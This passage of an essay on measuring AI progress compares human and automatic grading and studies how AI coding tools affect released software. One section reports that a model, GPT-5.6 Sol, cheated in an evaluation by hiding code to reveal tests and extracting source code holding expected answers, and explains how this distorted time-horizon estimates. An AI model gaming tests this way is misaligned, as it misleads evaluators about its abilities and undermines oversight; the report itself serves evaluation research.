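The human-graded work improved faster by one measure and more slowly by the other, and neither measure is clearly the right one. If workers often disagreed about what was acceptable, random errors in their grades would make the yearly gain look too small but leave the doubling time about the same. If they misjudged how long tasks take, the doubling time would look too short. Mertens and colleagues think these misjudgments are too small to explain the flat curve, because the typical reported length would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5.

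The tasks differ from METR's in setup as well as grading. Each model wrote a single answer of at most 700 words, with all the information in the prompt, while METR's agents ran programs and could try again. Still, the data show rapid progress under human grading, as do rising scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

To isolate the effect of automatic grading, researchers would have to grade the same work both automatically and by human review across several generations of models. METR's study with open-source maintainers did this for code. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was too uncertain to show that acceptance follows a separate trend.

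### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In a June evaluation, METR (2026) could not reliably grade OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often exploited faults in the test environment instead of doing the task. In some cases it hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software.

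The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. The interval is so wide because leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model.

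METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

This kind of error can distort the growth rate because its size has changed over time. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues knew that models sometimes broke the rules on one of their tasks in ways a program couldn't detect, but found that these violations hardly affected the results. If cheating keeps getting more common, the usual rule will tend to flatten the trend, while missed cheating will steepen it.

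METR judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well be right, but because it relies partly on the trend, the evaluation can't be used to check independently whether the trend is continuing.

### From code written to software released

Another way to test automatic scores is to ask what happens when people use the systems. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone),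 as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been:

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for merging) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Autocomplete alone raised coding activity, measured by commits, by about 40% and releases by 10%. The gap widened with each generation of tools, and with all three, commits were up 180% but releases only 30%. Anyone who extrapolated from commits would have badly overestimated the growth in finished software.

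Releases differ from commits because a release requires much more than writing code. Automatic counting isn't the cause, since a program can count both equally easily.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for a reviewer's time. As an illustration, suppose code and human effort count equally at one stage of a project and both start at 1:

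output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

With an exponent of −3, which follows from the elasticity, doubling the amount of code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%. A model's test scores could therefore accurately measure its coding ability even if the model has only a small effect on finished software.

Poor quality could produce the same pattern. If much of the extra code is bad, reviewers will reject it or developers will spend longer repairing it. Demirer and colleagues can measure quality only indirectly, through how much people use the software. On four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a small audience. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good or people need time to discover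 them, and the data don't show which.

The study also covers mostly public projects and leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have adopted them just as they were about to get busier. Demirer and colleagues found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the extra code is mostly bad, releases will grow only as its quality improves. If review is the bottleneck, releases could jump as soon as AI can do the reviewing, even if models get no better at writing code. A forecaster who extended the slow growth in releases would miss that jump.
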